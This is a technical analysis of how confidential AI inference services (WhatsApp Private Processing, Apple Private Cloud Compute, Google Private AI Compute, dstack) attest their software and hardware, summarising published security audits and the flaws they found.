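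The first measurements in a TPM usually come from the host's own firmware, so an operator who can replace that firmware may be able to falsify them. Intel's technology reduces this problem by having the processor enforce the later measurements. Like the guest's launch measurement, the host's registers describe only its startup.

If the operator rents its machines, the provider's certificate on the TPM is probably more useful to the user than the hypervisor's hash, because it gives her evidence about physical access, which neither AMD's report nor Intel's covers. If the operator owns the building and issues its own TPM certificates, the extra evidence comes from the operator itself, which she was trying not to trust.

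## A worked appraisal: WhatsApp Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta can't read them. But summarising a long group chat can require a larger model than a phone can run. Private Processing runs such models on Meta's servers and is meant to keep the messages hidden from Meta. Its users face the same problem as the user in the running example, because Meta both operates the hosts and builds the guests.

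The service splits its work among several confidential VMs on AMD SEV-SNP. An orchestrator receives the user's request, and a predictor runs the language model on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, to hide the user's network address from Meta's systems while they choose a machine. Without the relay, an insider who had compromised one machine could steer a chosen person's requests to it.

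### What the phone checks

For each new connection, an attestation agent in the orchestrator generates a key pair and requests a report from the secure processor. REPORT_DATA holds digests of the public key and of an attestation bundle. The bundle contains a random number from the phone, AMD's certificates, and signatures showing that the guest's software appears in a transparency log. Meta lists the checks that the app then makes, which come down to these:

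1. AMD's certificates link the key that signed the report to the AMD root key stored in the app.
2. The guest policy, platform settings and patch levels meet the app's requirements.
3. The report matches the connection's public key, the bundle and the phone's random number.
4. Current log signatures cover the launch digest and the other artifacts that the app's policy requires, and they come from the right section of the log.
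5. None of these artifacts is on the revocation list.

In the fourth check, the app accepts any launch digest that Cloudflare, which keeps the log, has signed in the right section, or namespace. This replaces the usual comparison against a fixed reference value, so Meta can release a new guest image each week without updating the app.

Cloudflare's signature shows that Meta published a digest, not that anyone approved the software it identifies. If Meta logged an image that copied messages, phones would accept it until it expired or Meta revoked it. Meta says it aims to ensure that any attempt to weaken the privacy guarantee either makes the system fail or becomes publicly discoverable.

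The phone checks only the orchestrator before sending a request. The orchestrator checks the predictor, the guest that runs the model, in the same way, so the user's evidence about the predictor depends on the orchestrator's code. Users can turn on transparency reports, which are off by default. These include attestation details for every guest that processed their data, so a researcher can examine the predictor's evidence afterwards.

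### From the launch digest to the model

The launch digest covers the firmware, kernel, initrd and command line. The firmware is Stage0, which Meta modified to take the hashes of the other three from QEMU, as in measured direct boot. The initrd then checks the root filesystem. A reviewer should confirm that the host can't change the disk after this check.

The root filesystem contains the attestation agent and a package loader, but the application arrives separately:

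1. Before the guest starts, the host puts the package, its manifest and its log signature in a shared folder.
2. The loader copies the package into the guest and hashes it.
3. The loader compares the hash with the manifest and the log signature.
4. If they match, the loader starts the container.

The loader starts the application container only once, at boot, so Meta has to reset the guest to change the application. The manifest has separate hashes for the container's image and configuration, whereas other systems put the hash of a container policy in the host-data field.

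Models, system prompts and kernel caches also need a valid log signature before the guest loads them. They all count as bound, but to Cloudflare's signing key instead of a fixed hash. The launch digest can't identify any of them, since different container versions may run on the same base image. A verifier must read their digests in the attestation bundle, and can trust that list only after accepting the measured code that produced it.

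The predictor checks its GPUs during boot. The host supplies NVIDIA's reference measurements, so the predictor must verify NVIDIA's signature on them. Meta also builds the permitted versions of the GPU's video BIOS and the NVSwitch firmware into the check, so old versions can't pass.

Some approved code sends data out of the guest on purpose. When a request needs recent information, the model can write a web search query, which the guest sends to Meta's ordinary servers in plain text. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, so up to 500 characters per prompt, based on a private conversation, can leave the protected machines. The app shows the queries, and users can turn web search off.

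### Trail of Bits' review

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), written at Trail of Bits, the company that disclosed the LUKS2 flaws. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing the service in February 2025, before it launched, with access to its source code and running machines.

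They reported 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. By the final report in August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight still open were all of low or informational severity. All eight high-severity findings concerned attestation or something it failed to cover.

The team didn't attempt physical attacks or review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware or Cloudflare's part of the log. Meta was still planning to put its applications in containers, so the team could only comment on the design. The team warned that an application that broke out of its container could produce attestation reports with false container hashes. The review is therefore little evidence of how well Meta built the container system described in its October 2026 white paper.

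### Host inputs outside the measurement

The review's finding TOB-WAPI-13 concerned a disk image through which the host gave each guest its configuration files and certificates. One of those files set environment variables for a program that ran in the guest with full administrator rights, so a malicious insider could have used the file to make the guest run unapproved code.

The attestation report would still have contained the approved launch digest and a valid signature, because the hardware had hashed the genuine software that read the file but not the file itself. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits each value to 50 characters, all of which must be on a short list of safe characters. Hess and colleagues marked the finding as resolved. The file is still unmeasured, so the protection depends on the measured code that restricts it.

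Finding 17 was that the guests were vulnerable to BadAML, the attack through the host's ACPI tables. The reviewers confirmed this by using a table to write a recognisable value to a guest's memory. The launch digest stayed the same because it didn't cover the tables. Meta adopted its modified Stage0 in response, and the reviewers marked this finding as resolved too.

Published accounts of the ACPI fix differ. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a custom bootloader that verifies the tables' signatures. Meta mentions only "checks against ACPI table corruption". Hess and colleagues are more exact in their fix review, where they explain that the launch digest includes the table's expected hash and that the bootloader checks the host's table against that hash.

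The difference matters because the attacker may be a Meta insider:

| Possible check | Could an insider get a new table accepted without changing the launch digest? |
|---|---|
| Expected hash in the launch digest | No |
| Signature | Yes, with the signing key |
| Simple checksum against corruption | Yes, by recomputing the checksum |

Meta most likely uses the expected hash. Hess and colleagues examined the fix, and the blog post adds that tampering with the tables will change the measurement, which fits a hash in the launch digest better than a signature check.

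The fix review refers only to secondary tables, called SSDTs. The main table, the DSDT, also contains bytecode, so researchers who get the Stage0 binary should confirm that the check covers the DSDT too. They also need the approved tables to judge what the bytecode does. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta publish these tables and the QEMU command that generates them.

### Valid signatures that proved too little

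The phone originally accepted several kinds of evidence that it should have rejected.

Finding 8 concerned patch levels, which appear both in the attestation report, where the secure processor's firmware writes them, and in AMD's certificate for the signing key. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could have made it report the latest patch level and any launch digest. The signature would still have been valid, because old firmware has a genuine key for its own patch level. The app compared the reported level with its minimum but not with the certificate. The finding is resolved, and the app now checks the certificate's values for the boot loader, the secure processor's operating system, the SNP firmware and the processor's microcode.

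In finding 7, the attestation report included a hash of the connection's public key but no random value from the phone. Someone who extracted the matching private key from a guest once could have reused the old report on an ordinary server. The report would still have contained a genuine measurement of an approved guest, and every signature would have verified, but the phone would have been connected to the ordinary server instead of that guest. Meta resolved this by having the report include the random value the phone sends at the start of each TLS connection.

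Finding 10 was that the app accepted reports from any AMD SEV-SNP processor, including those outside Meta's data centres. According to Hess and colleagues, signing keys extracted from compromised chips were freely available online, and AMD still issued certificates for those chips. An attacker could have used such a key to forge a report showing any approved measurement.

Meta now records the machines it enrols and logs a digest of each processor's certificate. Researchers can check that log for chips whose keys are known to have leaked. But the reviewers considered the finding only partly resolved, because outsiders can't tell whether a logged chip is in Meta's custody. Meta plans to add host attestation that others can verify cryptographically.

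Hess and colleagues also advise against using AMD's separate signing keys for cloud providers here. A single compromised processor could leak the provider's key, and that processor would not need to appear in Meta's log.

Two other high-severity findings involved missing checks, and Meta resolved both:

- Phones and guests verified Cloudflare's signature but not the namespace. A digest from an unmonitored test log would have passed.
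- The guest turned on the GPU's confidential mode but didn't verify the GPU's report, so it couldn't distinguish a genuine GPU from a device imitating one.

Some weaknesses remained in what a host could observe. In 2025, Meta's kernel didn't support several guest-policy protections, including ciphertext hiding, so the app couldn't require them. The reviewers also noted that the software that splits messages into tokens accesses memory in patterns that depend on the text, so a host that watched those patterns might learn something about the messages. They didn't test this attack, and Meta left the finding open.

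### Private models and images that outsiders couldn't rebuild

Finding 15 was that the guests loaded model weights from pickle files, which can run code. If a malicious Meta engineer had hidden code in an approved file, the launch digest and the model's digest would both still have matched the log. Only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement could have inspected the file's contents. The finding was informational, and Meta resolved it by replacing the software that loaded the models. It now uses the model server vLLM with safetensors files.

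A related flaw, finding 19, was still open at the end of the review. The digest of a private artifact covered the contents of its files, in order of their names, but not the names themselves. Two directories with the same contents under different names could therefore have the same digest, and the guest might use a file for a purpose that its reviewers hadn't expected. Meta replied that private artifacts can't introduce executable code. That limits the damage, but a prompt or a set of weights can still change the service's answers.

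Checking an artifact's digest helps only if the guest acts on the result. In finding 23, the reviewers altered an artifact and restarted the guest. The verification program printed an error, but the main service started anyway. The launch digest would have been correct, because it covered both the verification program and the faulty startup settings. Meta fixed the settings, so the service no longer starts if verification fails.

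In Finding 18, Hess and colleagues reported that Meta's engineers compiled the guest images' firmware by hand and stored it on an internal server, and that outsiders couldn't rebuild the images from public source code. One engineer could have slipped a small change into the firmware. Meta would have logged the altered image's launch digest, and every phone would have accepted it.

Meta has since automated its builds and now records the versions and digests of open-source components. These measures make it harder for one employee to change an image unnoticed, but outsiders still had to trust Meta's build system. The reviewers therefore considered this high-severity finding only partly resolved.

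### NCC Group's review

Another security company, NCC Group, also reviewed the service for Meta. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the work and made 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and had one low-risk issue pending.

NCC Group independently found that old guest images could be accepted indefinitely because nothing checked the age of their log signatures. It also found that guests started unneeded network interfaces assigned by the host, which could have let data leave undetected. Meta fixed both problems during the audit.

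CyberInsider also reports that the service used Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model, for its summaries at the time. With an open model, Meta could in principle publish the exact files and hashing procedure so anyone could recompute the logged digest. Meta instead treats all models as private artifacts.

### What the log can prove

The transparency log makes up for only some of this secrecy. Cloudflare gives each entry a timestamp, a signature and a number called an epoch, but Hess and colleagues point out that nothing cryptographically links one epoch to the next. Cloudflare could show one researcher a digest for an epoch and later show another researcher a different one. They would discover this only by comparing their copies.

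The reviewers suggested linking the entries with a running digest:

    D_new = SHA-256(D_old ‖ T)

Here T is the digest of the new artifact. This is the extend operation again. Two researchers with the same latest value would know that they had the same history. For the longer term, the reviewers recommended a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes like the one in dm-verity), which also allows short proofs that a newer log contains everything in an older one.

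Hess and colleagues rated the problem informational because Cloudflare and Meta would have to collude to deceive users this way, and collusion was outside the review's scope. Meta left the problem open. In October 2026, Meta still described the log as a simple third-party log without a Merkle tree.

Researchers may also get an image late. Meta promises to release binaries to "eligible researchers", but it may hold back those containing embargoed security fixes, typically for up to 90 days. The reviewers reported that guest images expired after three weeks, so phones could stop accepting an image before any outsider could inspect it. If the image was malicious, researchers could still prove it later, but by then it would have processed users' messages.

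The table below applies the four labels to the service. "Binaries" means that Meta promises them to eligible researchers.

| Layer | Label | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Stage0 firmware | Measured | Binaries |
| Kernel, initrd and command line | Measured, as hashes that Stage0 must check | Binaries |
| ACPI tables | Bound to a hash in the launch digest, according to the fix review | The hash; the reviewers asked Meta to publish the tables |
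| Root filesystem | Bound to a hash in the initrd | Binaries |
| Application containers | Bound to the log's signing key | Binaries |
| GPU kernel caches | Bound to the log's signing key | Probably the files, since Meta says no private artifact contains code |
| Model weights | Bound to the log's signing key | Only a digest |
| System prompts | Bound to the log's signing key | Only a digest |
| GPU firmware | Measured by the GPU; the predictor checks the report | NVIDIA's reference measurements |
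| Environment settings from the host | Not covered; measured code restricts them | The code that restricts them |
| Transparency log | Outside the hardware's measurements; phones trust Cloudflare's signature | Signed entries, with no Merkle tree to prove that everyone sees the same history |

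## Comparing the designs of other confidential AI services

Like Meta, Apple and Google run confidential AI services that handle real users' data. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too large for an iPhone. Google released Private AI Compute in November 2025, and Google's *Private AI Compute* names two Pixel phone features that use the service, Magic Cue suggestions and Recorder summaries. Anthropic's paper on confidential inference describes a design, which isn't evidence of a deployed service, and Google's test of Gemini in a TDX guest was a single evaluation. dstack, an open-source platform from Phala Network, lets developers run their own containers in confidential VMs.

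All of these services have to account for the model server, its settings and its weights, as well as the first code that runs. They differ in how much of this they fix before launch and who checks the rest.

### Fixed and generic images

When a service uses a fixed image, the launch measurement depends on everything the service will run, usually through measured direct boot and root hashes. A service with a generic image instead uses a measured loader, which binds the application later through a policy hash, a runtime register or a signing key.

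Generic images need fewer reference values, but they can permit unwanted combinations of software. Suppose the company in the running example serves five models on eight machine configurations. Over 12 weeks, it releases a new model server every week and a new operating system every fourth week.

    fixed image:      12 releases × 5 models × 8 configurations = 480 launch measurements
    generic image:    3 systems × 8 configurations              =  24 launch measurements
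                      12 servers × 5 models                     =  60 application digests

The verifier needs 480 values for the fixed image and 84 for the generic one. But if she checks the two generic lists separately, she accepts 24 × 60 = 1,440 combinations. The extra 960 combinations pair a server with an operating system from a different month, such as the newest server with the oldest, least patched system. To exclude them, she must either have a rule about which releases belong together or promptly stop accepting old values.

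Updates are slower with a fixed image. Changing one line of the server's configuration requires a new build, a new launch measurement and a restart, after which the guest must reload the model weights into the GPU. With a generic image, the operator can replace a container without rebuilding the operating system and, on some platforms, without restarting the guest.

Start-up time depends on how the guest gets its files. A fixed image starts quickly from a dm-verity volume and slowly from a large initrd. A generic guest usually has to fetch its containers. A 20 GB container image takes 16 seconds to download over a 10 Gbit/s connection, and hashing it at 1 GB/s takes another 20 seconds unless the guest hashes the data as it arrives.

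Tinfoil, which rents out models on NVIDIA GPUs, combines the two designs by tying the weights to the launch measurement through a configuration file. For a verifier, this works like a fixed image, but Tinfoil doesn't have to build a new operating system for each model.

### Apple's signed releases

The original PCC runs on Apple's own processors, so its attestation doesn't use SEV-SNP or TDX. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), each server, or node, gets its operating system and services from *cryptexes*, signed bundles of code and data. Darwin-init, the first program to run after the kernel, fetches the node's configuration, downloads and installs the cryptexes, and then restarts all the software above the kernel.

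Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC) rules out any mechanism that would widen privileged access at runtime, such as loading additional software. PCC is therefore closer to a fixed image than WhatsApp's service is, although each node assembles its image during boot.

According to a text by Apple that a forum user reposted on ComputerBase, the user's device itself checks that a node's attested measurements match a release in a public log before encrypting its request key for that node. A node running unlisted software may receive the request but can't decrypt it. Apple also claims in this text that code signing ensures that the attestation includes all code on the node. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software images of every production build.

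Outsiders can examine these images without applying to Apple for each one. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a Virtual Research Environment for Macs, which can check the log's consistency, download a release's binaries and boot them in a virtual machine. WhatsApp's binaries, by comparison, are available only to eligible researchers.

Apple's promise about attestation covers code. Model weights are data, so a user can't tell from the promise alone whether the measurement identifies the model that answers her. The research environment runs demonstration models, so researchers can use it to test how the server software handles a prompt but not how the production model responds.

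*Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that PCC has no reproducible build, so nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source code produced the running software. This limitation is real but smaller than the post suggests, because devices compare measurements of binaries, and outsiders have those binaries. A researcher can analyse the machine code that runs, although this takes much longer than reading source code. The post is also wrong that Trail of Bits audited "the same stack" at WhatsApp, because WhatsApp's service uses neither Apple's processors nor Intel's.

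Apple also commissions outside checks of its procedures. In Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young reports on its examination of management's claims about controls over PCC's provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026. Such an examination covers how a company manages a system and doesn't replace a review of the code.

### A flaw in how PCC nodes boot

Sentry's researcher, Drinor, found a serious flaw in darwin-init with the help of Apple's research environment. Apple assigned it the number CVE-2026-20685, and he received $150,000 for it. The flaw worked like this:

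1. darwin-init downloads an archive named in the node's configuration and reads its first four bytes to choose an extractor. It recognises two Apple formats and sends everything else, including ordinary tar archives, to a general extractor.
2. The general extractor adds each file name in the archive to the path of a temporary directory without checking the name. A name with enough `../` steps therefore leads out of that directory.
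3. darwin-init runs with full administrator rights, so it writes the file wherever the name points on the writable volume.
4. The file is still there when the node's normal services start.

Two checks could have stopped this attack. One was a function to validate the bundle's configuration, but its body was empty in the published source. The other was a SHA-256 digest for each bundle, but it was optional, so an attacker who supplied the configuration could leave it out.

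Drinor used the flaw to redirect the node's telemetry, including data about inference, to a server he controlled. Apple's privacy claims depend partly on nodes releasing only approved fields. His file was data on a writable volume, so all the node's signed programs could have been genuine. Trail of Bits found a similar weakness in WhatsApp's service, where approved software read a settings file that the host could change.

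The researcher controlled the configuration in his test. An attacker would need the same control over a production node, which an outsider is unlikely to have but an insider might. The finding also supports Apple's decision to publish its binaries, because publishing them let someone outside the company boot a release and look for mistakes.

### Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs

In June 2026, Apple announced that new PCC workloads would run in Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the main hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says that PCC now uses its confidential GPUs for inference. As flyingpenguin points out, these machines don't include Apple's own security processor, so users have to trust three other hardware companies.

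The design's most unusual feature is that it attests the host as well as the guest, as Converge Digest reports. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop attackers with privileged access outside the guest, who could, for instance, use side channels. Apple therefore includes the firmware, host software, guest operating system and application in what users must trust.

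According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this service so that outsiders could judge the host's software. Researchers who want to use the source code as evidence still have to match it to the measured binaries.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who extracted one of Intel's signing keys should therefore be unable to impersonate a PCC node with that key alone. The ledger otherwise has the same limits as Meta's list of processors.

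The software inside the guests is meant to limit what an attacker can do after launch. A separate process reads the raw network data of each request. The shared inference software restarts after a short time, so an attacker who takes it over should soon lose control. Another confidential VM holds the attested keys and receives no outside input.

These claims all come from the companies that built the service. Apple said in June that the service would move gradually towards its full protections during a summer preview. It promised to publish all binaries, give researchers access to live nodes and update its security guide later in the year. Researchers therefore need to establish which protections a current device requires before it sends a request.

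### Private AI Compute and Google's internal checks

Google runs the model on its own AI processors, called TPUs. A frontend receives each request, a pipeline selects a TPU machine, and a filter checks the answer. These other servers all run in SEV-SNP guests, but the TPU machines aren't confidential VMs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes them as a hardened platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Nobody can open a command shell on them, and the Titan chip anchors their attestation.

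The phone doesn't compare a launch measurement with a reference value. The security company NCC Group reviewed the service for Google, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, give the steps that replace this comparison:

1. The phone's software includes a fixed public key for the service.
2. The private key stays in Keystore, Google's internal key service.
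3. The frontend sends its attestation to Borg Prime, the program that manages tasks across Google's network. If Borg Prime recognises the software, it issues a signed token.
4. Keystore uses the private key on the frontend's behalf only if the frontend has a valid token.

The phone treats a working connection as evidence that Borg Prime approved the frontend. If Borg Prime approved a frontend that copied prompts, the public key would be the same and the phone would connect as usual. Google also describes mutual attestation between the phone and the frontend, but it confirms that servers are checked against "internal reference values" and that phones accept any server that can use the key.

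Anderson and colleagues conclude that this arrangement gives users strong protection against malicious employees, but not against Google as an organisation. Google could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified frontend. The only remaining protection would be the relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly, which hide users' network addresses.

The reviewers call Google's power unavoidable because the company also builds the TPUs, which must have access to the data they process. This argument is more convincing for the hardware than for the software. Apple also builds its own processors, but its devices check each node's measurements against a public log. Google would have to plan a hidden circuit long before a chip reached the data centre, but it could issue a false token at any time.

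Google publishes digests of the service's application binaries in a ledger before the binaries handle requests. But only Google and the people it gives access to its internal systems can check a binary. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

The reviewers also found gaps in the instructions for tracing a published signature back to source code:

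- The instructions didn't explain how to validate the signing keys, so an auditor who followed them could accept a signature made with an attacker's key.
- The identifier for a set of keys was a hash of three fields joined by spaces. If the last two fields were "alice bob" and "charlie", the hash would be the same as for "alice" and "bob charlie".
- The reviewers couldn't easily tell whether some binaries read configuration packages that the log didn't track. If so, somebody could change a security setting while every logged digest stayed the same.

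Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review and listed 11 findings, none rated above medium. The review excluded the SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps, so it provides little evidence about host inputs or launch measurements, where reviewers of WhatsApp's service found serious flaws.

In one of their notes, Anderson and colleagues describe a function in Oak Session, the open-source library that connects the phone to the frontend. The function ties an attestation to a session, and it reported success even if no attestation had succeeded. Other code should prevent that situation, but they recommended that the function return a failure.

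The reviewers also looked at crashes, which can expose prompts even when all the software is approved. Google showed them over a shared screen that three main programs produced no memory dump when they crashed. Google staff could still read the programs' error output. Google says its systems remove user data from this output, but the reviewers could not verify this.

### dstack's application register

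dstack runs generic images in TDX guests. The developer describes an application in a file called `app-compose.json`, which lists its containers, the permitted environment variables and any script to run before the containers start. According to zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), MRTD covers the firmware, RTMR[1] the kernel and initrd, and RTMR[2] the command line. The command line contains the dm-verity root hash of the operating system's files.

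The guest then records the application by extending RTMR[3] with an application ID, the SHA-256 hash of `app-compose.json` and an ID for this guest. It requests the keys for its disk and its encrypted settings only after this. If the host-data field MRCONFIGID isn't zero, the guest also compares it with the hash of `app-compose.json` and stops if they differ.

By default, the application ID is the first 20 bytes of the hash of the original `app-compose.json`, and it doesn't change when the developer updates the file. A client that checks only the ID would therefore accept a later version that logs prompts, so it must also check the hash of the current file.

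A dstack server includes its TDX report and event log in the certificate for its encrypted connection. The client checks the certificate and Intel's signature, replays the log, and confirms that the report contains the connection's public key. An ordinary web browser ignores this extra data, so the user needs special software to check it. The dstack-mr tool calculates the expected measurements for the operating system and can run on a machine without TDX.

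dstack doesn't identify a model's weights automatically. A developer can include them in a container image and refer to that image by its digest, or have the server hash them while loading. The server can also ask dstack's agent in the guest to add the weights' hash to RTMR[3]. Otherwise, the operator may be able to change the model without changing any of the registers.

### zkSecurity's audit of dstack

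Two zkSecurity consultants audited dstack for Phala between 26 May and 13 June 2025. They reviewed the guest agent, the setup tool, the operating system's build recipes and the code for attested connections. They didn't fully review the key server or the library that verifies TDX reports, and recommended separate audits of both.

A security review of dstack produced 14 findings, one of them high-severity. OVMF, dstack's firmware, has two configurations for TDX, and dstack used the one that treats the host as trusted. MRTD would have identified this firmware correctly, so a user who compared it with dstack's published value would have seen a match. Phala switched to the configuration that treats the host as an attacker.

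These are the other main findings on measurement and verification:

| Finding | Effect on attestation | Phala's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could name container images by tag | A new image under an old tag leaves RTMR[3] unchanged | Agreed to require digests for production in its documentation and examples |
| Nothing authenticated the encrypted environment variables | The host can replace permitted values without changing a register | Expanded its documentation and planned an authentication mechanism |
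| RTMR[3] left out two configuration files | Changes to those files don't appear in the report | Documented why it considers measuring them unnecessary |
| The demonstration key server ignored the hash of `app-compose.json` | RTMR[3] reveals a changed application, but the server still releases its keys | Documented the risk |
| The verification library checked one of eight debug bits | None yet, because the other seven are reserved | Now rejects a report if any of the eight is set |
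| The library didn't check for revoked certificates | A report signed with a revoked key could pass | Added the check |

Encrypting the environment variables kept them secret but didn't show who had written them. The host could get the application's public encryption key from the key server and use it to encrypt its own values. The guest accepts only the variables listed in `app-compose.json`, so the damage depends on which ones are listed.

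Phala fixed its verification library but used documentation to address several findings about applications. A user who recognises the dstack operating system therefore can't assume that an application running on it is safe. She has to check that the application's `app-compose.json` refers to images by digest and doesn't permit dangerous variables.

The production image also included QEMU's guest agent, a program that lets the host run commands inside the virtual machine. It started automatically if the host attached a certain virtual device. Attaching the device at launch would have changed the runtime registers, and attaching it later failed only because the virtual machine had no suitable slot. zkSecurity called this barrier "brittle", and Phala removed the program.

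zkSecurity gave only a low rating to a default that could matter a great deal for an AI service. dstack let the host read whatever a container printed to its logs. If a model server printed each prompt, the operator could read them all while every measurement matched. Phala planned to turn this off by default in production images.

The audit also missed a flaw in code it covered, the tool that sets up dstack's encrypted disks. None of its 14 findings mentions the unauthenticated LUKS2 headers that Trail of Bits disclosed four months later.

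### Four services compared

The table lists the two versions of PCC separately because their hardware and evidence differ. A dagger (†) marks a claim supported only by the operator's own statements.

| Question | PCC on Apple silicon | PCC on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute | dstack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the hardware measure? | All code on the node† | The guest and the host's software† | SEV-SNP guests, and the boot software of TPU machines† | Firmware, kernel and command line |
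| How does the service bind later code? | Signed bundles at boot, with no additions afterwards† | Apple must approve all PCC software† | Google's internal services authorise it | Hash of `app-compose.json` in RTMR[3]; container images only if named by digest |
| Does attestation cover the weights? | Apple's promise mentions only code | Apple's promise mentions only software | The public ledger lists application binaries | Only if the developer arranges it |
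| What does the client check? | The node's measurements against a public log† | Apple's approval of the software† | That the server can use a fixed key | Intel's signature, the registers, the event log and the connection's key |
| What can outsiders inspect or rebuild? | Binaries, in a virtual machine; no reproducible build, according to flyingpenguin | An open-source host stack† and, as promised in June 2026, all binaries† | Digests; binaries only with access from Google | Public source code and an operating system designed for reproducible builds |
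| What did outside reviewers find? | Sentry: a way to write files as administrator during boot | Apple promised researchers access to live nodes† | NCC Group: 11 findings, none above medium; SEV-SNP platform out of scope | zkSecurity: 14 findings, one high; key server not fully reviewed |
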